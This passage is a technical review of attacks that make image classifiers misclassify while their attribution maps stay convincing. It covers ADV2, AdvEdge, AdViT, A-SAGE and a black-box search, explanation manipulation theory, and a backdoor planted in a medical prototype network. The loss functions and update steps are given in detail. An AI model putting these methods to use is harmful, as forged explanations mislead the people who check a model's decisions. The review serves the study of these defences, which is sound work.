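GRAD had the lowest IoU scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the attack exploits the gradient to change the class, and GRAD uses the gradient as its map. In any case, a mean only slightly above 0.5 is weak evidence. By the reasoning in the last section, the share of maps that pass the 0.5 test is at least twice the mean, minus one, so a mean of 0.55 would guarantee only that at least 10% pass.

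Zhang and colleagues also built the method on StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels by small distances instead of recolouring them. StAdv has no fixed cap on each pixel, but its loss contains a third term that penalises uneven movement between neighbouring pixels, so the picture warps smoothly. As before, adding the map term gave maps much closer to the originals than StAdv alone did. MASK held up better against this version than the other interpreters did, so the ranking of interpreters by robustness depends on the attack.

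Another test attacked a competition-winning model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnostic categories with 82.27% weighted accuracy. The IoU between the maps before and after the attack exceeded 0.62 for all four interpreters. Of the study's tests, this one comes closest to a setting where a reviewer would depend on the map. But a lesion tends to sit in the middle of its photograph and fill much of it, so two maps can overlap there even if they are otherwise quite different. An IoU of 0.62 may therefore be weaker evidence of similarity here than it would be for a smaller or off-centre object.

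These early results come from two older convolutional networks and four interpreters, and from an attacker who knew everything about each. They established that a convincing map does not rule out an attack. Later work gives mixed evidence on how well the particular numbers hold up.

### The same aim under different rules

*Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2022) describes AdvEdge, which changes only the edges in the picture. Two other attacks target vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier: AdViT, from *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025), and A-SAGE, from *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (Zheng, Li and Liu, AAAI-26).

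| Attack | Classifiers | Wrong class | Budget per colour value | Iterations | Intended map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV2 | convolutional | one drawn at random | 0.031 | 800 to 1,200 | the original |
| AdvEdge | convolutional | one drawn at random | 0.031 | 300 | the original |
| AdViT | transformers | any | 0.031 | 20 | the original |
| A-SAGE | transformers | any | 0.063 | 12 | unlike the original |

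All four report misclassification rates near 100%, and comparing those rates would not show which attack is stronger. The useful comparisons come from researchers who reran an older attack alongside their own. One covers ADV2 and AdvEdge, and another covers ADV2, AdvEdge and AdViT.

### AdvEdge: changing only the edges

Abdukhamidov and colleagues concentrate on edges because neural networks are sensitive to them and people notice changes there less than in smooth areas. In the photograph of the dog, noise in the sky would be visible, but noise in the fur or along the outline might not be.

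The attack finds edges with a Sobel filter, a standard tool that compares the brightness on either side of each pixel and returns a high value where it changes sharply. These values form a grid of weights $E(x)$, and the PGD step becomes

$$x_{\text{new}} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big[x_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,E(x)\otimes \mathrm{sign}(\nabla \ell_{\text{adv}}(x_{\text{old}}))\big]$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A variant, AdvEdge+, uses a simple cut-off: pixels with an edge weight of 0.1 or less stay as they are, and all others take full steps. Abdukhamidov and colleagues describe the changes as falling on edges inside the region that the interpreter highlights. The update contains only the edge weights, though, so the map influences the result through the loss alone.

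The weighting in plain AdvEdge shortens the steps at weak edges but doesn't lower the limit on how much a pixel can change, so only AdvEdge+ keeps the smooth areas clean. If the weights run from 0 to 1, a pixel with weight 0.1 moves by 0.1/255 per step and reaches the full budget of 0.031 after about 80 steps in the same direction, of the 300 available.

The test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer collection modelled on ImageNet, with the same two classifiers and four interpreters as in 2018. Each attack aimed at one randomly chosen class, so the success condition matches ADV2's, although Abdukhamidov and colleagues call the attacks non-targeted. Under PGD, ADV2, AdvEdge and AdvEdge+ all scored 100% in every combination. Some attacks failed under two other frameworks, StAdv and C&W. C&W penalises the total size of the change, whereas PGD limits the change to each pixel. Success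 rates under these two frameworks ranged from 94% to 100%, and the three attacks were mostly within a point or two of one another. The exception was StAdv against ResNet-50 with MASK, where ADV2 reached 99%, AdvEdge 96% and AdvEdge+ 95%, a gap too large to be chance on 1,000 images.

The case for AdvEdge therefore depends on the noise rate. Both edge attacks needed less noise than ADV2 under PGD and C&W, with the clearest difference against MASK under PGD. They needed more under StAdv, presumably because a warp confined to edges has to be stronger to achieve the same effect. Abdukhamidov and colleagues found the same pattern in the later journal version, which added the classifiers VGG-16 and Inception-V3 and two datasets of tiny images.

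Part of the reduction comes from how noise is measured. The noise rate is based on structural similarity, which compares the noise with the variation already present in each area, so the same amount of noise lowers the similarity score less on an edge than in a clear sky. People are also said to notice noise less on edges, which is the idea behind the attack, but these experiments did not test whether people could see the difference.

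The re-run of ADV2 may be more informative than AdvEdge itself. As in the journal version, misclassification held up but confidence fell, and the fall depended on the interpreter. For ResNet-50 under PGD, the average confidence was 0.927 with GRAD, 0.715 with RTS, 0.553 with CAM and 0.535 with MASK, against at least 0.99 for all four in 2018. The maps were worse too:

| Interpreter (ResNet-50, PGD) | ADV2 in 2018 | ADV2 re-run | AdvEdge+ |
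|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.04 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| CAM | 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| MASK | 0.09 | 0.545 | 0.482 |
| RTS | 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.097 |

For MASK, the distance is six times the original figure. Inputs prepared against CAM rather than MASK gave a MASK map distance of 0.523, slightly better than the 0.545 from attacking MASK directly. The same holds for RTS, where inputs prepared against GRAD gave a distance of 0.092. In this run, ADV2's map term seems to have done little against MASK or RTS, even though the sample pictures look convincing.

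The re-run achieved near-perfect misclassification, but its maps were far from the originals, most likely because it used too few iterations. It stopped after 300, whereas Zhang and colleagues run ordinary PGD for about 400 before adding the map term. The photographs also differ, and the two teams may scale MASK's maps differently.

Both edge attacks also struggle to reproduce the original map when it is scattered across the whole photograph. They can also fail when the photograph lies close to the border between two classes, because a slight change can make the map highlight a different object.

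Time is a smaller obstacle, though MASK's nested search makes the attack much slower. With ResNet-50 under PGD, ADV2 took about 9 seconds per image for RTS, 15 for CAM, 33 for GRAD and 189 for MASK. For MASK with DenseNet-169, it took over five and a half minutes per image. The edge restriction had no consistent effect on running time.

### AdViT: transformers with the map kept in place

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and passes them through a stack of blocks. In each block, every patch receives information from the others, in amounts set by numbers called attention weights. A final layer, the classification head, turns the last block's output into class scores. Some researchers considered these models harder to fool than convolutional ones, and even harder with an interpreter attached.

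AdViT targets nine of them, from the DeiT, Swin, T2T-ViT and ViT families, with two interpreters. The first, the Transformer Interpreter, multiplies together one grid of patch-to-patch influence from each block:

$$C = \bar A^{(1)}\cdot \bar A^{(2)}\cdots \bar A^{(n)},\qquad \bar A^{(i)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A^{(i)}\odot R^{(i)})^+\big]$$

The matrix $A^{(i)}$ holds the attention weights of block $i$, $\nabla A^{(i)}$ measures their effect on the class score, and $R^{(i)}$ is the relevance passed back from the output. The operator $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, the superscript $+$ keeps only positive contributions, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the block's parallel sets of attention weights. The identity matrix $I$ represents what each patch carries forward unchanged.

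The second interpreter, IA-RED², works during classification. Small added modules score each patch, and patches that score below a threshold, such as 0.5, are excluded from later blocks. Its map shows which patches remain.

The loss again combines a class term and a map term. Normally only the last block feeds the classification head. In AdViT, Abdukhamidov and colleagues also send the output of every earlier block through the same head, which yields a provisional classification at each depth, and try to make all of them wrong. This requires no retraining. The map term is the squared difference from the original map, patch by patch, with $\lambda = 10$.

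AdViT caused misclassification every time on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the target model had classified correctly with over 70% confidence. This held for all nine models and both interpreters, and the mean IoU with the original maps was above 0.8 for every model and interpreter. By the same bound as before, at least 60% of attempts must have produced both a wrong class and a map that passes the 0.5 test. This is a stronger guarantee than ADV2's averages give for GRAD or MASK, but AdViT's task was easier because any wrong class counted as success.

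Confidence varied a good deal. The table averages it over the models in each family, next to ADV2 on the same photographs.

| Family | ADV2, Transformer Interpreter | AdViT, Transformer Interpreter | ADV2, IA-RED² | AdViT, IA-RED² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Swin | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| T2T-ViT | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| ViT | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.94 |

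AdViT leads throughout the comparison, and its maps were also closer to the originals than those of ADV2 or AdvEdge. The size of its lead is somewhat suspect, because plain PGD, which attacks only the classifier, reached a confidence of only 0.55 to 0.60 in the same comparison but 1.0 on ResNet-50 in 2018. AdViT ran for 20 iterations. If the older attacks had the same limit, ADV2 ran for a small fraction of the iterations it was tuned for. The difference between targeting one class and accepting any wrong class may also partly explain PGD's low score.

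The attack had weaker results with IA-RED², which Abdukhamidov and colleagues conclude is the more robust interpreter. One possible reason is that its map and the classification are linked, so an attack that preserves the map has to leave the classifier with largely the same patches showing the dog. For the DeiT models, though not the ViT models, the average confidence of 0.41 was also low enough that an operator who rejects uncertain labels would turn away many of these inputs, including most of those counted in the official success rate.

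### A-SAGE: a new map for the wrong answer

A-SAGE starts from a different idea of what would deceive a reviewer. ADV2 and AdViT leave the map on the dog. Zheng and colleagues want it to move, ideally to something that seems to justify the wrong label, and they call the result "explanation whitewashing". Their loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{attn}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{lrp}}$$

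$L_{\text{class}}$ pushes down the true class in three ways at once: through its raw score, its probability, and its lead over the strongest rival.

$L_{\text{attn}}$ rewards spreading the attention weights evenly, which it measures with entropy. Entropy is 0 bits when a patch attends to only one other patch. With 196 patches, the usual number for a photograph of this size, it peaks at $\log_2 196 \approx 7.6$ bits when the patch attends equally to all of them.

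$L_{\text{lrp}}$ deals with the map. It uses AttnLRP, an interpreter that passes relevance backwards through the transformer from the output to the patches. The attack runs it once on the clean photograph and labels the highest-scoring patches "key" and the rest "background". From then on it minimises

$$L_{\text{lrp}} = \text{mean relevance of key patches} - \text{mean relevance of background patches}$$

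which drains relevance from the dog and adds it to the lawn.

Zheng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class and classified correctly by all the models. With full access, A-SAGE made ViT-B misclassify 99.8% of the photographs, and made CaiT-S, ConViT-B and a distilled version of DeiT-B misclassify all of them. The budget was about twice that of the other attacks here, and any wrong class counted as a success. MI-FGSM, a standard attack that ignores explanations, succeeded in 95.4% to 99.7% of cases on the same four models, so we can't learn much about the new loss terms from these rates.

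The study reports the cosine similarity between the original map and the new one, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. The scores cluster around 0 for every model tested with full access, which means the original explanation is gone. But a map of pure noise would also score about 0, so the scores can't show the study's central claim, that the new map is believable.

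Only a handful of pictures support the claim that the maps are believable. In the most convincing one, ViT-B classifies an espresso as eggnog, and its map moves from the dark coffee to the white froth, which would be a plausible basis for that label. On another model, the map for the same picture only spreads into the background.

The design also gives some reason for doubt. The loss doesn't reward a map that is compact or fits the new label, and the entropy term favours attention with no focus. The published algorithm computes the map for the true class at each step, but a reviewer who sees the label "eggnog" would normally see the map for that label.

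The attack is more dangerous in practice when the map stays on the dog, because it then gets past any check that looks for displaced maps. If A-SAGE moves the map onto the lawn, such a check may catch it, since the result resembles the displaced maps that exposed ordinary PGD. The resemblance is lost if the new region happens to suit the new label, as froth suits eggnog.

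## Why a prediction and its explanation can be changed separately

ADV2 aims to change the classifier's answer from "dog" to "goldfish" while keeping the attribution map on the dog. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the map describes only part of the classifier's behaviour. If it gave the full reasons for an answer, a new answer would need a new map. They call the mismatch between the map and the classifier the prediction-interpretation gap, and they argue that it lets an attacker manipulate the classifier and the interpreter at the same time.

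The attack's success is only weak evidence for this. The altered photograph still shows the same dog in the same place, so keeping the map on the dog may be easy. A harder test is to require the attack to produce a map unrelated to the photograph.

### Maps with no connection to the picture

For each photograph, Zhang and colleagues drew a rectangle or a circle at a random position and angle. The target map was 1 inside the shape and 0 outside it. ADV2 attacked ResNet-50 and had to produce both this map and a randomly chosen wrong class.

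| | GRAD | CAM | MASK | RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| $L_1$ distance from the new map to the original map | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| $L_1$ distance from the new map to the target shape | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Smallest possible distance from the original map to the target shape | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The last row follows from the two above it by the triangle inequality. For CAM, the new map is 0.50 from the original and 0.04 from the target, so the original was at least 0.46 from the target. The attack therefore closed more than 90% of that distance for CAM, at least 83% for RTS and at least 44% for MASK. For GRAD, the original map may have been as close to the target as the new one, so the averages don't show that the attack moved the map closer. Still, Zhang and colleagues judge the sample maps similar to their targets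 for all four interpreters.

In a second test, the target map came from an unaltered photograph of a third class. For example, a photograph of a dog might be classified as "goldfish" but have the map of a lighthouse. The misclassification rate was 100% for every interpreter, with an average confidence of at least 0.99.

CAM's formula shows where this freedom comes from. In a network like ResNet-50, the score for a class is, up to a constant, the average of the class's CAM grid:

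$$z_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} m_c[i,j] + b_c$$

The classifier uses only the total, so large values on the lawn raise the score for "goldfish" as much as large values on the dog, whereas a reviewer looks only at where the large values are. The attacker can also adjust 150,528 colour values (three for each of 50,176 pixels) to control only 49 grid cells, so it is not surprising that CAM's maps came so close to their targets.

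Zhang and colleagues suggest that each of the other interpreters is incomplete in a different way: GRAD captures only the gradient, MASK ignores everything inside the network, and RTS may represent the classifier inaccurately. An attacker then has to keep the classifier's behaviour normal in only one respect, which fits their finding that inputs prepared against one interpreter rarely produce convincing maps in another.

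Some independent evidence suggests that attacks leave traces elsewhere in the network. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) extracts recurring visual concepts, such as a windshield, from a network's internal layers and compares them before and after ordinary attacks. When an attack changed a prediction from fire truck to taxi, the concepts and their importance changed too. Strong attacks replaced some concepts, though in rare cases no concept changed. The attacks tested were not designed to preserve the concepts, so the study doesn't show whether the traces would remain if an attacker tried to do so.

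### How a gradient can jump while the output stays the same

The gap is so far little more than a name for the fact that the two can be moved separately. For gradient maps there is a more precise account, from Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They begin with an explanation-only attack, which minimises

$$\lVert h(x') - h_t \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert^2$$

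where $h(x')$ is the map of the altered picture $x'$, $h_t$ is the target map and $f$ gives the network's outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second holds the outputs still. For each of six explanation methods, they attacked 100 ImageNet photographs and took the target from a different photograph. A picture of a dog, for instance, received the map of a cat. No classification changed, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001. In one demonstration the heatmap spells out "this explanation was manipulated".

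A network with two inputs is enough to show how this can happen:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

This network outputs the larger of its two inputs. At $(1.01, 1.00)$ the output is 1.01 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so a gradient map gives all the importance to the first input. Changing each input by 0.01, to $(1.00, 1.01)$, leaves the output at 1.01 but changes the gradient to $(0, 1)$, so the map now gives all the importance to the second input.

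In general, the images that give a network the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. A ReLU network's surface consists of flat pieces that meet at folds. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the output fixed, but the gradient changes direction abruptly at each fold.

Dombrowski and colleagues turn this picture into a theorem by replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve whose parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply it bends. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU. For two points $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface, and under mild conditions,

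$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d(p,p_0)$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface, $d$ is the distance measured along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. In the two-input network with $\beta = 1000$, the first input's importance falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005 between the two points. With $\beta = 1$, it falls only from 0.5025 to 0.4975. The theorem gives an upper limit on manipulation, so it doesn't prove that a given network can be manipulated that far. But it explains why sharp bends in the surface allow large manipulations, and why smoother explanations are harder to forge.

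A dual attack usually needs the opposite: the output must change and the map must not. Flat pieces help with that. On a single piece the gradient is constant, so the score can rise without any change in the map. If the gradient averages 0.001 in size per colour value and every colour value moves by 0.031 in the helpful direction, the score rises by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times 0.031 \approx 4.7$$

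A real perturbation of that size would cross many folds. The interpreter now explains the "goldfish" prediction, so the gradient of the goldfish score has to resemble the earlier gradient of the dog score. The attacker therefore has to raise the goldfish score and change the direction of its gradient.

Doing both is possible only if the direction that raises the score differs from the direction that turns the gradient. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, work this out for small networks. A small change $\delta$ to the picture changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. With a single unit, $S = q(w\cdot x)$, both effects are strongest along the same direction, and disturbing the explanation disturbs the prediction too. With a layer of hidden units the two directions separate:

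$$\nabla S = \sum_j v_j\, q'(w_j\cdot x)\, w_j, \qquad H\delta = \sum_j v_j\, q''(w_j\cdot x)\,(w_j\cdot\delta)\, w_j$$

Here $w_j$ holds the input weights of unit $j$, $v_j$ is its output weight and $q$ is its activation function. The score rises fastest along a mixture of all the $w_j$. If the $w_j$ are perpendicular to one another, the gradient changes fastest along the single $w_j$ with the largest $|v_j\,q''(w_j\cdot x)|\,\lVert w_j\rVert^2$. If 100 units contribute equally to the gradient, the angle between these two directions is $\arccos(1/\sqrt{100})$, about 84 degrees, so the attacker can move the input along one direction while barely moving it along the other. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured these angles on 1,000 small CIFAR-10 images and describe the directions as orthogonal.

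Their experiments on 512 ImageNet photographs suggest that these maps are unstable even without an attack, which makes an attacker's task easier. Adding random noise of 8 brightness steps per colour value left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than the interpreters. A gradient map is supposed to show how sensitive the network is to small changes at one input, and it does so correctly before and after the attack. The two-input example supports them, since both of its gradients are right. But a reviewer who sees "goldfish" wants to know why the score is high, and sensitivity to small changes doesn't answer that. An accurate gradient map can therefore still mislead the reviewer, and computing the gradient more precisely would not help.

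Folds cannot be the whole story, because interpreters that never compute a gradient have similar trouble. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) adds slight random noise to handwritten digits. The class probability barely moves, but the explanations vary considerably, in some cases dramatically for occlusion, which covers parts of the image and watches the output, and for LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered copies. (LIME chooses its copies at random, so some of its variation may have nothing to do with the noise.)

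Training also leaves much of the gradient undetermined. Natural photographs fill a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel arrays. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a function defined on such a surface can be extended to the whole space with any chosen derivatives in the directions that leave the surface. For example, if two pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every image of a dataset, the functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $101x_1 - 100x_2$ agree on all of those images, but their gradients are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(101,-100)$. Accuracy on the dataset gives no reason to prefer one of these gradients to another.

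### What integrated gradients guarantee

Some interpreters do tie the map to the prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate the need with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034, so a gradient map would show the feature as almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $\bar x$, such as a black image, to the picture:

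$$m[i] = (x[i]-\bar x[i])\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar x + t(x-\bar x))}{\partial x[i]}\,dt$$

In the example this gives the full 0.993. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(\bar x)$, a property called completeness.

Zhang and colleagues use the same idea to limit what an attacker can do. They take a classifier with two classes, where $f$ is the probability of the class that the attacker wants. Let $u = x_* - x_\circ$ be the change to the picture, and let $v[i]$ be the average gradient for pixel $i$ on the straight line from the original picture to the altered one. The change in the prediction is then

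$$f(x_*) - f(x_\circ) = \sum_i u[i]\,v[i]$$

Each product $u[i]\,v[i]$ is the attribution that pixel $i$ receives when the original picture serves as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues take the sum of the absolute values of these products as the change in the explanation. Positive and negative terms can cancel in a plain sum but not in a sum of absolute values, so

$$f(x_*) - f(x_\circ) \;\le\; \sum_i \big|\,u[i]\,v[i]\,\big|$$

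For two pixels with $u = (0.1, -0.1)$ and $v = (3, 1)$, the products are 0.3 and −0.1. The prediction changes by their sum, 0.2, and the explanation changes by the sum of their absolute values, 0.4. No attack can make the change in the prediction larger than the change in the explanation, which is why Zhang and colleagues see a basic conflict here between ADV2's two aims.

The right-hand side measures the attribution of the change, whereas a reviewer would compare two ordinary maps, each computed from the usual baseline. The same limit applies to those maps. If both explain the same output from the same baseline, completeness implies that their sums differ by exactly $f(x_*) - f(x_\circ)$, so their total absolute difference is at least $|f(x_*) - f(x_\circ)|$.

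Even so, the limit protects very little. The largest possible change in a probability is 1. Spread over the map's 50,176 pixels, it requires an average change of only

$$\frac{1}{50{,}176} \approx 0.00002$$

per pixel. How large that is relative to the map depends on the map's own scale, since integrated-gradients scores can be tiny as well. But an even shift leaves the order of the pixels as it was, and it vanishes completely when software stretches the heatmap between its lowest and highest scores. The bound restricts the total and places no restriction on where the change goes, much like CAM's score.

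Completeness constrains the attacker even less when there are many classes, because the interpreter usually explains whichever class the model predicts. Suppose "dog" has probability 0.99 before the attack, "goldfish" has 0.99 after it, and both are close to 0 for the black image. The values in each map then add up to about 0.99. Identical maps would satisfy completeness, so it no longer forces the explanation to change.

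The bound also does not restrict an explanation-only attack, since the map can change by any amount while the prediction stays fixed. Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated six explanation methods, including integrated gradients. Integrated gradients may still be harder to attack in practice, since Ghorbani and colleagues found it the most resistant of the three attribution methods in their main tests. ADV2's main tests did not include integrated gradients.

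### Models that are interpretable by construction

Adding an interpreter to a finished classifier may itself be the mistake. In a model that is interpretable by construction, the explanation is a step in computing the prediction, so an attacker ought not to be able to change the two separately.

Prototype networks are a popular type of interpretable deep learning system. An encoder converts each patch of a photograph into a list of numbers, called a latent vector. The network compares these vectors with a stored set of prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a class. Each prototype is shown as a picture of a training patch whose latent vector is close to it, so the explanation takes the form "this wing looks like that wing".

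In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested how far those pictures can be trusted. They trained ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, to recognise bird species. They then replaced each prototype with the most similar patch vector from a collection of car photographs and trained the model further to adjust it to the new prototypes. The simple swap in the table instead assigns car photographs to bird species at random, and the network's normal training procedure then chooses prototypes from them.

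| Encoder | Accuracy with bird prototypes | With cars, simple swap | With cars, matched by vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

The best model lost only 1.5 percentage points. One of the altered models recognises a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembles a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. This is possible because the network calculates with the vector, while the person sees the picture attached to it, and pictures that look different to a person can have similar vectors. The gap between what the network calculates and what the person sees is now in the middle of the network instead of at its end.

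A reviewer would probably be suspicious of a bird classifier whose explanations showed headlights, at least if the patches were large enough to recognise. Prototypes from 13 bird species outside the training collection would be much harder to spot, and the CaiT model kept 85.6% accuracy with them. Both versions require full access to the model and leave the photograph being classified unaltered. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence against the claim that such models are interpretable than as a counterpart to ADV2.

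The second experiment by Baniecki and Biecek comes closer to a dual attack. It plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the answer whenever a small trigger pattern appears in the image. The target was PIP-Net, another prototype network, which classified skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. The attack trains the network to give the opposite label to images with the trigger. Another loss term keeps the latent vectors of these images close to those of the same images without the trigger, so that the explanation hardly changes. The trigger switched the answer in 82% to 91% of skin images and 75% to 84% of X-rays, depending on the encoder. In the strongest case, accuracy on clean skin images fell from 87.6% to 87.5%.

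These rates measure only how often the answer switched, not what happened to the explanation, so the joint success rate is again unknown. In the sample explanations, the network often left the trigger unmarked, but it highlighted the trigger in some failures. A variant called a red herring drops the term that preserves the explanation, so the network can produce misleading evidence for the new answer. This variant switched up to 97% of answers.

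PIP-Net's last layer receives only the prototype scores, so an attack can't change the answer without changing at least one score. The attack succeeds by making that change look plausible. In one example, the answer switched because of a single new prototype that a doctor would have no obvious reason to question.

Concept bottleneck models replace the prototypes with named concepts. The network first estimates, for example, whether a bird has a red crown or a hooked beak, and then chooses the species from those estimates. Baniecki and Biecek consider this design safer because training ties each concept to human labels and a person can check "red crown" against the photograph. They did not test this claim by attacking such a model themselves.

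*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) describes small input perturbations that remove concepts from a concept-based model's estimates or add false ones, without changing the predicted class. The attack in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) is the most similar to ADV2. It produces nearly identical images with the same concept predictions but a different predicted class. The attack runs projected gradient descent against the class and checks the concepts at every step. When a concept is about to flip, it cancels or reverses the pixel changes responsible.

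An attacker can change a model's predicted class without changing the concepts it reports if the design lets some information bypass those concepts. The same can happen in a strict bottleneck, where all information passes through the concepts, if people see each concept only as present or absent while the last layer uses the underlying scores. Suppose a model has ten concepts, lists a concept as present when its score exceeds 0.5, and answers "woodpecker" when the ten scores add up to more than 5. With five scores at 0.9 and five at 0.2, the total is 5.5 and the answer is "woodpecker". If an attacker lowers the five high scores to 0.6, the total falls to 4.0 and the answer changes, but the list of concepts stays the same.

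Attackers can also shift concept read-outs, which draw on a language model's internal activity to estimate which concepts it is using. For bottleneck models, at least, one easy improvement is to show people the scores that the last layer receives. In the woodpecker example, a reviewer would then see that the model had become much less certain about all five concepts.

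## What attackers can do with less knowledge of the system

ADV2 and its successors follow the gradients of both the classifier and the interpreter, so the attacker needs a copy of each. An attacker who uploads pictures to a web service has neither. They can prepare the altered picture on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the target, or they can repeatedly submit pictures and adjust them according to the results. Many black-box attacks combine the two methods.

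In the gray-box case, the mildest restriction, the attacker lacks knowledge only of the interpreter. This could easily happen when a company builds on a public pretrained network. The misclassification rate doesn't fall, because the interpreter plays no part in choosing the class. To get the intended map, however, the attacker has to prepare the picture against one interpreter and hope that the real one reacts in the same way. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that it rarely does. Abdukhamidov and colleagues, in their journal paper on the edge-based attack AdvEdge, recomputed the maps of 100 altered pictures per interpreter and describe transfer as high for most classes.

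### Searching with the target's scores

QuScore assumes that the attacker can submit pictures and see the probability of every class, but knows nothing about the network's architecture, parameters or training. The journal version, *Stealthy Query-Efficient Opaque Attack Against Interpretable Deep Learning* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025), describes an attacker who has some idea of the kind of data the target handles, a surrogate classifier trained on public data, and an interpreter for that surrogate.

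Suppose the target is the classifier VGG-19 and the photograph shows the dog on the lawn. The attacker takes ResNet-50 as the surrogate, attaches class activation mapping (CAM) to it and runs AdvEdge for 300 iterations. This produces five altered photographs that the surrogate misclassifies while its map stays on the dog. The attacker submits them to the target and stops if it misclassifies one.

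If none does, a microbial genetic algorithm takes over, which is a simple form of evolutionary search. It picks two of the five candidates at random and compares how sure the target is of "dog" for each. The candidate that leaves the target less sure is the winner. Writing $\delta[i]$ for a candidate's change to colour value $i$, the algorithm builds a child from the two parents:

$$\delta_{\text{child}}[i] = \begin{cases}\delta_{\text{winner}}[i] & \text{with probability } 0.7\\[2pt] \delta_{\text{loser}}[i] & \text{with probability } 0.3\end{cases}$$

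The search then reverses the direction of each change with a probability of 0.0001, which affects about 15 of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 photograph. The resulting child replaces the loser. The search continues until the target gives a wrong label or the attacker has used 50,000 queries.

The search compares candidates using only the target's class scores, and the attacker has no access to the target's interpreter. If the explanation map still looks normal, that is because the starting candidates already suit the surrogate's interpreter. Where all five candidates have the same colour value, their children can differ from it only through the rare reversals, so the search mostly recombines changes that AdvEdge has already made. The attacker also has to use the final picture without seeing its map, whereas an attacker with ADV2 can compute the map first and discard a bad result.

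Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested QuScore on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against four targets, with CAM and gradient saliency as interpreters and ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169 as surrogates. (No model served as its own surrogate.)

| Target | Misclassification | Mean queries | Mean confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 100% | 158–180 | 0.41–0.44 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 189 | 0.54–0.55 |
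| DenseNet-169 | 99–100% | 210–232 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Inception-V3 | 95% | 363–480 | 0.42–0.46 |

The median was 5 queries in every setting. This equals the size of the starting population, so transfer from the surrogate alone appears to be enough in at least half of the successful cases. Another experiment also suggests that transfer accounts for much of the attack's success. Abdukhamidov and colleagues took images that had fooled one target and tested them on another model. Across ImageNet and the two CIFAR collections, an average of 69% fooled that model too, and the average intersection over union (IoU) with the original maps was 0.90.

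However, the surrogates and the targets were all trained on ImageNet's training photographs. The journal version's threat model assumes the attacker has no access to the target's training data, so the experiments gave the attacker more than the threat model allows. Success rates might be lower against a private model trained on private pictures.

*Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) reports the same figures for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169 with CAM, so the three papers count as one experiment.

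The evidence on maps is decent but harder to interpret. The journal version specifies that the IoU scores cover only successful attacks, which raises the lower bound on attempts with both a wrong class and a map scoring above 0.8 from 45% to 47.5%. Gradient saliency gave the best scores, with medians above 0.9, while CAM's were less stable on VGG-19 and Inception-V3. This is surprising because gradient saliency had the lowest overlap of the four interpreters in the 2018 tests of ADV2. However, QuScore's scores are averages over nine thresholds, so the two sets of numbers probably measure different things.

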